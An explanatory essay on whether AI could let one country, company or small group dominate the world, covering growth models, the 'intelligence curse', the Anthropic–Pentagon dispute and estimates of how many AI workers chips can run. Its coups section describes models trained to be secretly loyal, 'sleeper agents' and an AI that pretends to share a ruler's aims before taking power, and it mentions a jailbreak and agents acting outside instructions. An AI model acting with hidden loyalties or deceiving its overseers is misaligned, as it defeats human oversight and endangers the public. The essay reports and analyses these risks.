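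No country makes everything it needs. The chip industry depends on companies in many countries, including ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Without ASML, the United States would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader with the same share of world output as before. If output doubles every year or even every week, the leader would soon recover the loss, and its government might accept it in exchange for dominance. The leader could also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

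This reply works only if all economies shrink by about the same proportion. If a leader with 60% of world output shrank to a third of its former size while the rest of the world shrank by half, their outputs would be equal. The recovery might also take longer than Davidson suggests, because in his equation an economy a third as large grows a third as fast.

### Copying

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. A follower can buy the leader's product and take it apart instead of making each discovery itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly with techniques that American companies had developed. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it spent more computation on a question, and the graph alone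 made similar systems easier to build. Anyone who can rent the leader's model can also copy some of its abilities through distillation.

Copying weakens the argument that a leading country could outgrow the world. Growth accelerates in these models because everybody can use an idea at once. If foreigners can use the leader's ideas, its research speeds up their growth too. A country's size gives it an advantage only if its ideas stay inside its borders.

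Davidson also expects ordinary business to spread the technology. If American companies have the best AI, it will be worth most when combined with workers, raw materials and factories, most of which are in other countries. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. A single American supplier could keep most of the profit, but if several competed, the German company might keep it instead. In either case, the robots would be in Germany. American firms might eventually buy the foreign factories, or tell their AIs not to help anyone copy the technology, but Davidson leaves open how well this would work.

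To stop the spread, the government would have to forbid sales that make its own companies richer. England tried something like this during the industrial revolution, when it banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Erdil and Besiroglu report that people smuggled machines, blueprints and workers out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s, until Parliament gave up and repealed the bans. Davidson suggests that a modern government might try harder if democratic allies extended their existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian rivals, or if a small group seized power and pursued dominance for its own sake.

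Other people think copying would nearly stop anyway. Workers carried England's secrets abroad in their heads. But once AIs do the research, few or no humans need to know the secrets, a foreign government can't place a spy among the staff, and the leader's AI can defend its computers against weaker attackers. Copying might also be too slow to matter. If the leader is progressing 100 times faster than normal and foreign engineers need two years to understand a product, the leader will have made two centuries of normal progress by the time they finish.

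This is a strong argument if the followers have only human engineers. If they have good AI too, it should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, since copiers start with clues. Less spying would also leave the larger channels open, because most technology spreads through products and publications, and a thief might still steal the weights. The disagreement is therefore about how far behind the followers' AI is and whether anyone will sell them better AI. Researchers can already measure the lag between today's developers. A six-month lag would hardly matter if the economy doubled every ten years, but it could be decisive if the economy doubled every month.

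### Would the winners stay together?

Members of a bloc that excludes everyone else may also learn to exclude each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson gives several reasons why they might join anyway. They might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises never to split. He finds two other reasons more convincing. An ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, and a smaller group within it might have no equally strong cause to unite around. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. But it would need some source of power over the richest half, and its citizens'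 labour could not provide that power if machines did all the work.

Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world combined, but only if it ran a determined and well-organised campaign to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort, and he is unsure whether the spread of technology would keep even an American-led bloc below 90% of world output.

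Even a country with 90% of world output might not dominate the world. The American economy is already many times larger than Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia, because Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country decades ahead in technology might find a way to disarm its rivals or survive their attack, but that would be a further step than outgrowing them, and a much less peaceful one.

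### Resources that nobody owns

A country might also grow by taking unclaimed resources. Some are in the high seas, but most are in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle increase output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. It would then control more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources.

Davidson is unsure whether the race for space would be winner-takes-all. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries saw what was at stake and hurried to claim their own. In that case space would not change anyone's share. Or the first country to arrive might take nearly everything, perhaps after promising to leave other countries alone on Earth.

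Space could make a lead permanent even if everyone claimed resources in proportion to their output. A country far ahead in technology would normally lose its advantage once it ran out of things to discover and the others caught up. But if it had 90% of world output while countries were dividing up the solar system, it could claim 90% of the energy and keep it after its technology had become common knowledge. A two-year lead would not be enough if claiming the solar system took fifty years.

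### Could one company do it?

A company would be better placed than a country to refuse sales that would help its competitors, because a government has to restrain thousands of firms that want to make such sales. Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world.

The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might be the first to automate its research, and use its temporary lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, win favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. It would then control nearly all the world's skilled mental work, but almost none of its factories, machines and buildings. Davidson values those at roughly $400 trillion, far more than the company could afford.

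So the company would have to build machines that build more machines before anyone else caught up with its AI. Davidson supposes that it starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has. If it doubles once a year, which was his estimate for the period just after AI matches human ability, the company has only $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need more than eight years to match the rest of the world's $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything in the meantime. Davidson later decided that this estimate was too pessimistic, because the company's AI might have improved itself far beyond human ability before the nine months began.

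Existing firms would have some bargaining power too. Firms such as ASML could help the company build factories much faster, but they could demand a large part of the profits, or wait a few months and work with the company's nearest rival. They could not wait for a rival if the company could keep its monopoly for years. A government would also have time to notice that a private company was acquiring the industrial base of a great power, and would have strong reasons to intervene.

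## Political argument and cases: workers who cannot quit, organise or die

A government that tried to stop one company from buying up the world's factories would need officials, police and soldiers to do it. Rulers and employers have always depended on people to carry out their orders, which gives those people some power over them. L Rudolf L's essay on capital after AGI is largely about what happens to politics if AI ends that dependence.

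### Money, incentives and entrenchment

If AI could do almost all paid work, money would buy results more directly than it does now. An AI mathematician would prove routine software correct all day for anyone who paid for the compute. Investors could start hundreds of AI-run companies without having to find founders.

States would also have less reason to look after people. A feudal lord grew rich by taking everything from illiterate peasants except what they needed to survive. Industrial states did better with skilled workers, efficient markets and a middle class that could afford to buy things, so they had reason to build schools and allow some freedom. L Rudolf L argues that this alignment between states' and people's interests is recent and depends on people being useful. If AI did the work, a state competing with its rivals would gain more from another data centre than from another school.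 Its citizens could no longer threaten a damaging strike, or argue that investing in them would make the country stronger in ten years.

People who are already rich or powerful would be hard to displace. Newcomers have usually risen by being exceptionally good at something, such as science or business, and L Rudolf L expects AI to close most of these routes. Politics might stay open longest, because voters probably want human politicians and politicians make the rules. L Rudolf L thinks redistribution is unlikely to correct the imbalance, because inequality has fallen sharply in the past only through total war, revolution, state collapse or plague.

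The main worry is that everyone else would depend on the goodwill of whoever was in charge, even if nobody was poor. L Rudolf L calculates that once American billionaires' fortunes had doubled 16 times, 1% of that wealth could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This would take four years if the fortunes doubled every three months. In the essay's best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone is comfortable and hardly anyone can change their position.

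The claim about money follows fairly directly from the assumption that AI can do the work. The claim about states needs more support, because governments also respond to voters, courts and moral beliefs. L Rudolf L considers democracy the best protection available, but notes that only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies. The claim that entrenchment would be permanent is the least certain. Roman emperors and medieval lords also looked secure, and a rich incumbent with access to every new technology can still back the wrong one.

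### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago named the argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay that builds on one by Rudolf Laine (L Rudolf L). Drago and Laine then expanded it into a series with the same title (2025). The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil revenue does not need productive taxpayers, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them.

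Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, and it may prepare for the oil to run out. AI could do those jobs too, and it would not run out. Companies would face similar incentives. Silicon Valley firms offer high salaries, shares and free meals because they need scarce engineers. They would have no reason to continue if AI did the engineering. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

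Drago and Laine's own examples show that revenue from natural resources does not determine how a government treats its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that the difference arose because most Gulf monarchies, and Oman in particular, faced credible threats of revolt and built welfare states to prevent it.

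Norway avoided the curse in another way. It was a stable democracy with capable officials and little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already quite democratic did not.

The comparison therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that rulers who live on resource revenue can neglect their people. Whether they do depends on institutions and the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that autocrats with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would have less to fear from a revolt, and could withdraw any concessions they had made. If they are right, strong institutions matter more than the oil cases imply, because rulers would no longer face the threat that worked in Oman. Whether they would be free of that threat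 depends on how AI affects exit, politics and death.

### Exit: the supplier can leave

In 1957, eight researchers left the California laboratory of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of them later founded Intel. Shockley kept his building and his financial backing, but his business never recovered from losing the people who knew how to do the work. Employers who want to keep skilled people have to treat them well, and rulers have a similar problem when talented subjects can emigrate.

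A copy of a model cannot leave for a better offer, but competitors can still get its skills through theft or distillation. A company whose model is stolen can still do the work, as Shockley could not after its engineers left, but it loses exclusive use of the skill. For a firm that hopes to win everything, losing that exclusivity may matter more than losing the ability to do the work.

Most businesses do not own the model they use, so their supplier can also withdraw it. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic shut down access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them. Mike Masnick writes on Techdirt that the government acted because of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that it had heard about from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the episode to a phone call from Amazon's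 chief executive, Andy Jassy. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards.

A company that had replaced a department with Fable 5 would have lost the whole department that evening, over a dispute it had no part in. Human employees rarely all leave on the same day. Customers can reduce this risk by using several suppliers or by running an open-weight model, which anyone may download, on their own chips. Both precautions cost money, and the open-weight model may be worse. Replacing employees with AI therefore exchanges many small risks of resignation for a rarer and much larger risk, and gives the power to withdraw labour to the supplier or the supplier's government.

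### Politics: refusal by training

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled and called a general strike. Transport and public services stopped, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up within days. The rebels had enough soldiers to take the capital, but they could not run the country without the cooperation of its workers and officials.

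Copies of a model would not strike for higher pay or to remove a chancellor unless their training led them to. An owner might be able to check for this tendency in advance, with loyalty tests like those Shulman proposed for emulations. If the tests worked, someone in Kapp's position could use the copies to keep the trains and ministries running.

But models do refuse some orders, because their developers train them to. According to a federal appeals court's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Anthropic has blocked its Claude models from certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. The company also trains them to follow a "constitution", a document of general principles that include weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

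A customer who rents Claude gets the values Anthropic trained into it along with its labour. If a human employee objects to an order, the employer can offer more money, argue, or ask somebody else. These options are not much use against a trained refusal, because every copy has had the same training. The customer has to negotiate with the developer, which may care about things other than money. Training is also imperfect, and AI agents have sometimes acted outside the instructions of both their developers and their users.

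### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ran into this problem in 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and Anthropic refused. In March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

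The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could interfere with Claude when the military needed it. Officials pointed to the company's ability to change the model's weights and safeguards. They also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, though Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. At a hearing in May, the government argued that the company might "pull the plug at any time", in the words of Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

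On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority read the law to mean that a supplier that can manipulate a product to deny its use is a risk whatever its motives, though it did not think Anthropic had bad intentions.

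Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not go on using old versions forever. On this reasoning, a developer keeps influence over a model after delivering it, even if the developer never changes the copy the customer is running.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered subversion and deceit, not a contractor openly enforcing limits it had announced. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

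A federal court in California had reached the opposite result on August 27, in a case about a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair process. She issued a permanent injunction, according to a post by Cathy Gellis on Techdirt. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin doubted the Pentagon feared sabotage, because it kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation. Hegseth had also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies the country needs, and using it would have meant treating Anthropic as essential.

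The D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the statute in her case, which defines risk more narrowly than the one before the D.C. Circuit. But the two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it wanted to punish Anthropic for its views, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it was responding to the refusal of a contract term.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

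The facts of the dispute matter more to the question of who directs a model than which court prevails. The Pentagon had far more money and force than Anthropic, but it could not simply order Claude to do what the company had trained it not to do. Anthropic could refuse, but it could not make the Pentagon keep buying, and even Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Either side could refuse to work with the other, but neither had full control. If other developers accept "any lawful use", though, Anthropic's refusal does more to keep the company out of uses it objects to than to limit the military. A government that trained its own models would not need a supplier's agreement.

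### Employees who can still object

People still build these models, and those people can quit or speak up. On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. The signatories warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow that progress deliberately.

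The signatories did not ask their own employers to stop. According to the letter, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so staff who won a pause at one company might only hand the lead to another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, were among those who signed, so this was not simply a protest by workers against their bosses. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who also signed, wanted AI companies to begin designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government became involved.

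Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, a competitor. But there were limits to what staff objections could achieve inside OpenAI. In March, chief executive Sam Altman told employees that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." CNBC reviewed a partial transcript, which Techdirt quotes.

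A letter has influence partly because its signatories are hard to replace. These signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which is the work many of the signatories do. If that work is automated, another letter from the same people would be easier to ignore. The letter shows that people inside these companies can still speak out, but it is not yet evidence that they can change what the companies do.

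### Death: new versions behave differently

When Alexander the Great died in 323 BC, he had no heir old enough to rule. His generals fought each other for decades and divided his empire. Most organisations survive a death more easily. Death also limits bad rulers, since a tyrant's subjects can at least expect the tyranny to weaken when he dies.

Weights do not age, but developers keep replacing their models with better ones. A customer who stays with an old version falls behind competitors, and one who updates gets a worker whose behaviour the developer may have changed. Human successors also differ from their predecessors, but an organisation usually replaces people a few at a time, whereas an update can change every copy on the same day.

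This limits how much an owner can rely on loyalty tests. Suppose a ministry spends six months checking that a model follows its rules. If the developer releases a new version every six months, the ministry would finish checking each version just as the next arrives. It could use models that are always somewhat out of date, or trust new ones it has tested less. If the ministry owns the weights, it can at least choose when to change them, but if it rents the model, it may have to switch when the supplier retires the old version.

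### Seizing power without many followers

Replacing one version of a model with another also lets a developer change whom it obeys. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make this point as part of their argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought. They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. If AI replaced them and obeyed one person, a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy.

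They describe three ways this could happen. The simplest is for the head of an institution to demand AI that openly obeys him. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. The robots then obey some illegal orders.

The head of an AI company might also tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would help build later ones with the same loyalty, and eventually some would control weapons. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they have an opportunity to act. Thousands of human spies would all have to keep the secret, but with copies of one compromised model, no human except the company's head would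 need to know it.

The remaining route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might control AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. They could use it to take over existing military systems. They might need only some of these systems, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the fight.

All of this requires AI much more capable than the models of 2025, and the first two routes also require governments and armies to rely on it. The argument works best as an account of what would remove an old constraint, the need for people's cooperation. Someone in Kapp's position in 1920 would have needed AI that could run a railway, a bank and a civil service as well as fight. If AI took over only some jobs, he would still need some people, who could refuse. But fewer people would have to agree, and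 they might be easier to select or bribe.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for each route:

- Developers should train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and put the same limits in government contracts.
- Independent teams should test models and examine their training data for hidden loyalties, with security strong enough to stop the company's own executives from tampering.
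- Developers should share their best capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive use of them.
- Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and ensure that no single person can command enough of it to seize power.

A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may be powerful enough to remove the safeguards first. The report concedes this for many safeguards, but argues that one person cannot remove others, such as contract terms built into the technology. It also argues that leaders may never consider a coup if no clear opportunity appears.

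The Pentagon dispute somewhat weakens that reply. The disagreement was about military use, and nobody accused Hegseth of planning a coup. But the Pentagon decided to stop using Claude when it could not get the model's limits removed. Buying from several suppliers, which the report recommends as protection against a secretly loyal model, also makes it easier to drop a supplier that refuses. Limits the law required of every developer would be harder to avoid than limits one company chose.

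Sharing powerful AI prevents one group from having exclusive access to hacking or weapons skills, but it also gives more groups some access to them. Limited, monitored access might keep most of the benefit, as long as the people monitoring it are not the ones planning a coup.

### Reasons the rich might not stay in charge

If AI makes labour abundant, something else will limit production. L Rudolf L's conclusion depends on owners of capital being able to buy whatever that is. They could probably buy chips, electricity or minerals, although the people who own those now would gain at the expense of those who own software. Planning permission, public trust and the consent of voters would be harder to buy. In a country with working courts and elections, money can influence such decisions but does not reliably secure them, so a company with unlimited AI engineers might still wait years for approval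 to build a power station.

Owners also need someone to enforce their property rights. During the French Revolution, the state seized the estates of nobles who had fled, and their wealth did not save them. AI companies depend on governments too. Anthropic had spent billions of dollars on its models, yet a single government order made it withdraw two of them. Ordinary shareholders would be more exposed, since they rely on accurate records and honest courts to prove what they own and collect the income from it.

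This is a strong objection to the idea that private wealth alone will rule, but a weaker one to the idea that power will be concentrated, because a state that takes over the machines also needs its citizens less. L Rudolf L's argument was partly about states from the beginning. Expropriation would spread power only if the people who carried it out had to answer to the public, and an uprising is harder when the public cannot strike and the army does not need recruits.

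Finally, owners may lose control to the systems they own. A ruler who relied on AI for strategy, administration and defence would have no independent way to check its advice, and might approve decisions without understanding them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a worse case, in which someone stages a coup with AI that only pretends to share his aims. The coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself. By then he would have replaced the people who could have refused his orders, and who could also have helped him stop the AI.

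## Estimates: how many AI workers can the available chips run, and at what cost?

Replacing a civil service, or a company's engineers, with copies of a model would require enough chips to run the copies. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips could match about 7 million human workers on the tasks GPT-5 could do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is so wide that the calculation is more informative than the estimate it produced.

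### From tokens to workers

Epoch AI measured work in tokens, the units of text that models read and write. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. Epoch divided the number of tokens GPT-5 produces in a day by the number a person processes in a working day.

Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's daily output in two ways. The first estimate started from OpenAI's chips, which had about the same capacity for running models as 480,000 Nvidia H100s. Chips running a model do only a fraction of the calculations they are capable of, so Epoch AI put the useful total at about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate started from ChatGPT's usage, which was about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for businesses that connect their own software to the model,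 this comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

Human work is harder to measure in tokens, because people think much more than they say or write. Epoch AI used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

But this assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. To avoid that assumption, Epoch AI used software tasks that METR, a research group that tests AI agents, had timed people doing. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so the available chips could run 2.4 to 24 million AI workers. The median estimate of 7 million combines the two approaches.

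Some earlier estimates divided the available compute by the computing power of a brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's chips could match about 100,000 brains. Adjusting for an eight-hour workday would triple this to about 300,000, still below the low end of Epoch AI's interval.

The whole calculation fits in one line:

*N* = *C* / (*f* × *T*)

Here *N* is the number of workers, *C* is the operations available for inference each day, *f* is the operations per token and *T* is the tokens needed for a day's work. Epoch AI's estimates of *f* span a sixfold range, as do its estimates of how fully the chips are used, which affects *C*. The two methods of estimating *T* give figures from 240,000 to 8 million tokens, a 33-fold range. These errors multiply, so better data on chips alone would not narrow the estimate of *N* much. Researchers mostly need better estimates of *T*.

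Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but that doesn't mean OpenAI could have taken over 7 million people's jobs, because no value of *T* accounts for a job the model can't do at all. Newer models still fall short on some ordinary office work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

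Even so, 7 million is large compared with the number of people who develop AI. Leading AI companies together had about 10,000 employees when Epoch AI made the estimate, and not all of them were researchers. If models could do AI research, the chips could greatly affect that research even while adding little to the world's workforce, which is hundreds of times larger than 7 million.

### Bringing the estimate up to date

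The estimate is more than a year old, and OpenAI has many more chips now. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them for inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI ended 2025 with about 1.74 million and split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and research. This suggests that about 870,000 were used for inference, 1.8 times the earlier figure, so the same method would give nearly 13 million workers.

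Anthropic ended 2025 with about 1.19 million chips. If it divided them the way it divided its 2025 spending, about 40%, or roughly 470,000, ran models for users. OpenAI had almost the same number in the original estimate, so Anthropic would also have had enough for about 7 million AI workers.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity by the end of 2026, and suggests this would mean another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing capacity. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100-equivalents. If half of them ran models, and if today's models needed as much compute for a day's work as GPT-5 did, they could match about 50 million workers. The compute needed for a day's work is a guess, since a newer model may use far more or far fewer tokens.

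Spending has grown at a similar pace. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 total. Anthropic's spending reportedly doubled from around $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, and kept rising in the third. Much of the capacity under contract isn't built yet, so it can't run any copies. OpenAI had signed for 10 gigawatts of American capacity by April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), but it had only 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

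Epoch AI's more recent *Economic impact of AI* bases its worldwide estimate on the supply of memory chips instead of the number of calculations chips can perform. It estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they all use frontier models, or billions if they use efficient open-weight ones. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 7 million because it counts running agents, not the equivalents of human workers. An agent could work three eight-hour shifts a day, but it might not finish its task in that time, or ever.

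### How earlier forecasts have held up

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, April 2025) estimated how many chips there would be through 2027 and how a leading company would use them. It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Dean used OpenAI to represent the leading company, so readers can check the forecast's first two years.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate or report |
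|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 18 million | About 20 million sold, perhaps 16 million running |
| Leading company's average stock in 2025 | 1 million | OpenAI grew from 0.39 million to 1.74 million |
| Its compute spending in 2025 | $12.5 to $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Its compute spending in 2026 | $30 to $40 billion | $50 billion committed |
| Share of its compute serving customers in 2025 | 30% | About half |

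Dean's forecast of the number of chips was very close, but Dean underestimated 2026 spending and how much of the compute customers would use. Dean had fairly described the forecast of how many chips companies would have as "uncertain but informed", and the forecast of how they would use them as exploratory.

The forecasts of AI workers are for 2027, so they can't be checked yet. Dean expected the leading company to run 300,000 copies at the start of that year, each producing 230 tokens a second, on 6% of its chips. Whether this is fewer than 7 million workers depends on how one counts. The copies would produce about 6 trillion tokens a day, as much as 25 million workers would at human thinking speed, or between 0.75 and 7.5 million by the measure based on software tasks.

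A company can also run fewer copies to make each one faster. Every copy needs memory for the text it is working on, and fitting many copies onto each chip slows them all down. In one of Dean's examples, 1,000 of the inference chips expected in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies would together produce less than 7% as much text as the slow ones. The extra speed is worth the lost output if each step of a project depends on the one before, but not for reviewing 400,000 separate contracts.

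Other forecasters started from the chips used to train a model, which can run copies of it once training ends. When GPT-4 was the newest model, Tom Davidson calculated that OpenAI would be able to run about 3 million copies of GPT-5 this way, at ten words a second each. GPT-5's 19 trillion tokens a day equaled the output of about 16 million such copies, although they came from all of OpenAI's inference chips rather than one training cluster. In 2024, Dario Amodei expected that by about 2027 a developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In late 2025, OpenAI's chips could already run 2.6 million copies of GPT-5 at ten times human thinking speed. These forecasts were about right or too low on the number of copies, but they also made a harder claim about how capable each copy would be.

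### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

Capacity estimates describe what a company could run, but OpenAI has also published figures on what its researchers actually use. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked.

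For every eight hours a person worked, agents ran for 24.8 hours, including the time of agents that other agents started. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures running time. An agent might do a week's coding in one of those hours, or spend the hour on an approach that a researcher would have rejected at once.

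People still directed much of the work. Over roughly six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an agent to judge which tasks had succeeded and how long a person would have needed, so these are estimates too. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more chips to run them on, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

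The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. METR values a junior AI researcher's time at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. At these rates, the median researcher's agents cost about half as much as a junior researcher, and the agents of a researcher at the 90th percentile cost about as much as six.

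These figures also give a rough minimum for the cost of an agent's time. The top tenth of researchers, at $7,000 or more a day each, add at least $700 to the average across all researchers. The next 40%, at $600 or more, add at least $240. The average is therefore at least $940 a day, or about $300 for each agent-workday. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour of an engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, or $8 to $80 for a workday. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on hours of running time and the second on hours of human work replaced. Still, the gap is a reason not to estimate the cost of a day's work by multiplying the cost of a cheap benchmark task by eight.

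OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so its accounting cost is lower. But when chips are scarce, the list price is closer to the real cost, because OpenAI could have sold the same tokens to a customer.

### When another copy stops helping

Cheap copies are useful only while they keep making improvements. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring this limit with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to make quick progress on a small budget and then slow down, while people keep making progress, so agents are the better buy only below the horizon.

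METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Two of the most prolific contributors told METR that six of their records had taken about 140 hours and produced a combined 9.8% speedup. Using these interviews and an AI model's estimates of the work behind other records, METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

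METR then had six models try to beat a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but retesting showed that their gains were noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a 4% speedup.

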